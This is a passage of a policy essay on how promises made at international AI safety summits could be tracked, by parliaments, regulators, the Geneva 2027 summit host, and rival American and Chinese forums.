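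Guterres has political interest on his side. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway had issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and Finland's minister said the Bridgetown summit had heeded it (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). But the summit's closing Call to Action, as Xinhua describes it, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor, like each new host of the AI summits, will have to decide whether to pursue a deadline that someone else set.

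### Parliaments and regulators

Many parliaments can make a minister answer a question, which a UN forum can't do. They can also check a funding promise better than an outsider can, because they approve the budget the money has to come from. A member of parliament could ask how much of a research grant was new, and whether the institute had planned the work before the summit. This would need no new institution and hardly any extra money.

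Swiss politicians have shown that pressure from parliament can work before a summit. Andrey, a Green member of parliament, writes that members from every parliamentary group backed a motion asking for more ambition at the Geneva summit and the money to support it. The government hesitated, then recommended that parliament accept it. The same members could ask in 2028 what the motion achieved.

Andrey also wants Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity to become an independent testing body for AI, with results that other countries accept. His model is the Spiez Laboratory, which does this for chemical and biological agents. Such a body could help members of parliament with questions they can't answer themselves, such as whether a published test of hacking ability is any good. For now this is one politician's proposal.

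Parliaments are poor at checking joint promises because each minister can blame the other signatories. In some countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, parliament also has little power to embarrass the government.

Regulators have stronger powers over companies. The EU's AI Office and the authorities in California can already demand some of the documents that would show whether a developer followed its safety framework. But they enforce their own laws, so a summit promise matters to them only where it overlaps with those laws. Their records also may not be comparable if each regulator defines terms differently. New York and California have worked together on a definition of an AI incident, which should make their incident figures comparable.

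The American federal government may come to know more than anyone else about which models have had outside scrutiny before release, but publish very little of what it knows. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The process for deciding which models qualify is classified. According to Brookings, the order also doesn't specify what officials should do with the access beyond identifying those models, and its link to the tests by CAISI, the American safety institute, is unclear. Someone tracking the commitments could record that a company had joined but might never learn whether anyone had tested its model.

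### What Geneva might set up

The Swiss government hopes for partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit" (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). One of its two priorities is the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, so safety is back in the official description. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, told the UN dialogue in July that AI governance must be operational, La Télé reported.

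None of these statements mentions a tracker, an office or a budget for following up. The government has said that sponsors will not influence the agenda or political outcomes, and it estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. A small part of that sum would pay to keep a record of promises for several years.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) recommends having a way to track results in place before the Swiss summit. It summarises a roundtable with 42 participants and 55 written submissions. Two of the three moderators were Swiss ambassadors working on the summit, so the government heard the views directly. Contributors wanted a small number of practical products that other countries could reuse, such as templates for audits and formats for reporting incidents.

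After a summit, the host has little to gain from chasing other governments, and the signatories have no reason to accept a form they haven't seen. If the Swiss circulated the form in early 2027, with boxes for who will act, what they will produce and by when, negotiators would notice the empty boxes while they could still fill them. Some would object, and a few might withdraw a promise, but the host would at least know before the summit ended which promises nobody intended to follow up.

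These consultations are a limited guide to what the world wants from Geneva. Many of the participants came from Swiss universities, start-ups and large technology companies, and the organisers say the results are not statistically representative. The five priority areas are trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy, human rights and humanitarian law, and access for smaller states. None of the five is devoted to severe risks from frontier models. A tracker built around this list could cover a literacy toolkit in detail but leave out the datasets that ministers at Seoul planned to share.

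Switzerland could avoid that by including promises from earlier summits, even those its guests would prefer not to discuss. It could easily start before June, because the Swiss Federal Office of Communications is promoting a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva, which outside organisations can announce on the summit's website. A university or campaign group could use one to go through the Bletchley and Seoul promises line by line and invite the governments concerned to say what they had done.

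### American and Chinese forums

Any shared record would need to cover both American and Chinese signatories, but their governments are building separate forums. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai a year later. China presents it as a way to help other countries build their own AI capacity. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. The participants spoke anonymously at a forum hosted by an American think tank, and Chinese officials would no doubt describe the organization differently.

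The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU. The State Department then announced that it expected to fund three projects with between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot scheme to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. So governments can specify amounts and locations for non-binding cooperation when they care enough about the subject, but no summit promise about safety research is that specific about money.

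Neither the OECD nor the UN exists to check promises about AI safety, and neither would be credible as the keeper of a shared record. The OECD has the staff and experience, but China is not a member. The UN includes both China and the United States, but the United States sent only a White House adviser to speak at the July dialogue. The American government rejects global governance of AI, although it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which the hosts had delayed for a day to collect as many signatures as possible, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

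Given the American position, Washington would probably stay away from a body with oversight powers, of the kind Guterres seems to want. A list of public promises with links to public evidence doesn't need consent from Washington or Beijing. If governments refused to answer questions, the list would record that. It would miss work done in secret, as would any public record.

If one organisation can't cover both countries, two could keep separate records in the same format. Participants at Brookings said that Chinese AI law already uses the same broad categories of risk as the International AI Safety Report, namely misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society. At a UN conference in July, a Chinese research institute also invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing models. A tracker in Beijing and one in London could each record the promise, who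 made it, when it was due and the evidence, and a third person could combine the two records. The two trackers would probably disagree much less about whether a company had published a safety framework than about how good it was.

The bigger difficulty is that the Chinese and American governments have made few of the same promises. Both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which set no dates for research. The Chinese government signed neither of the Seoul texts, where governments set the clearest deadlines, and the American government refused to sign at Paris. However, three Chinese companies have accepted the Seoul company commitments, Zhipu at the summit and MiniMax and 01.AI later. Anyone keeping track can still ask them for the safety frameworks they promised.
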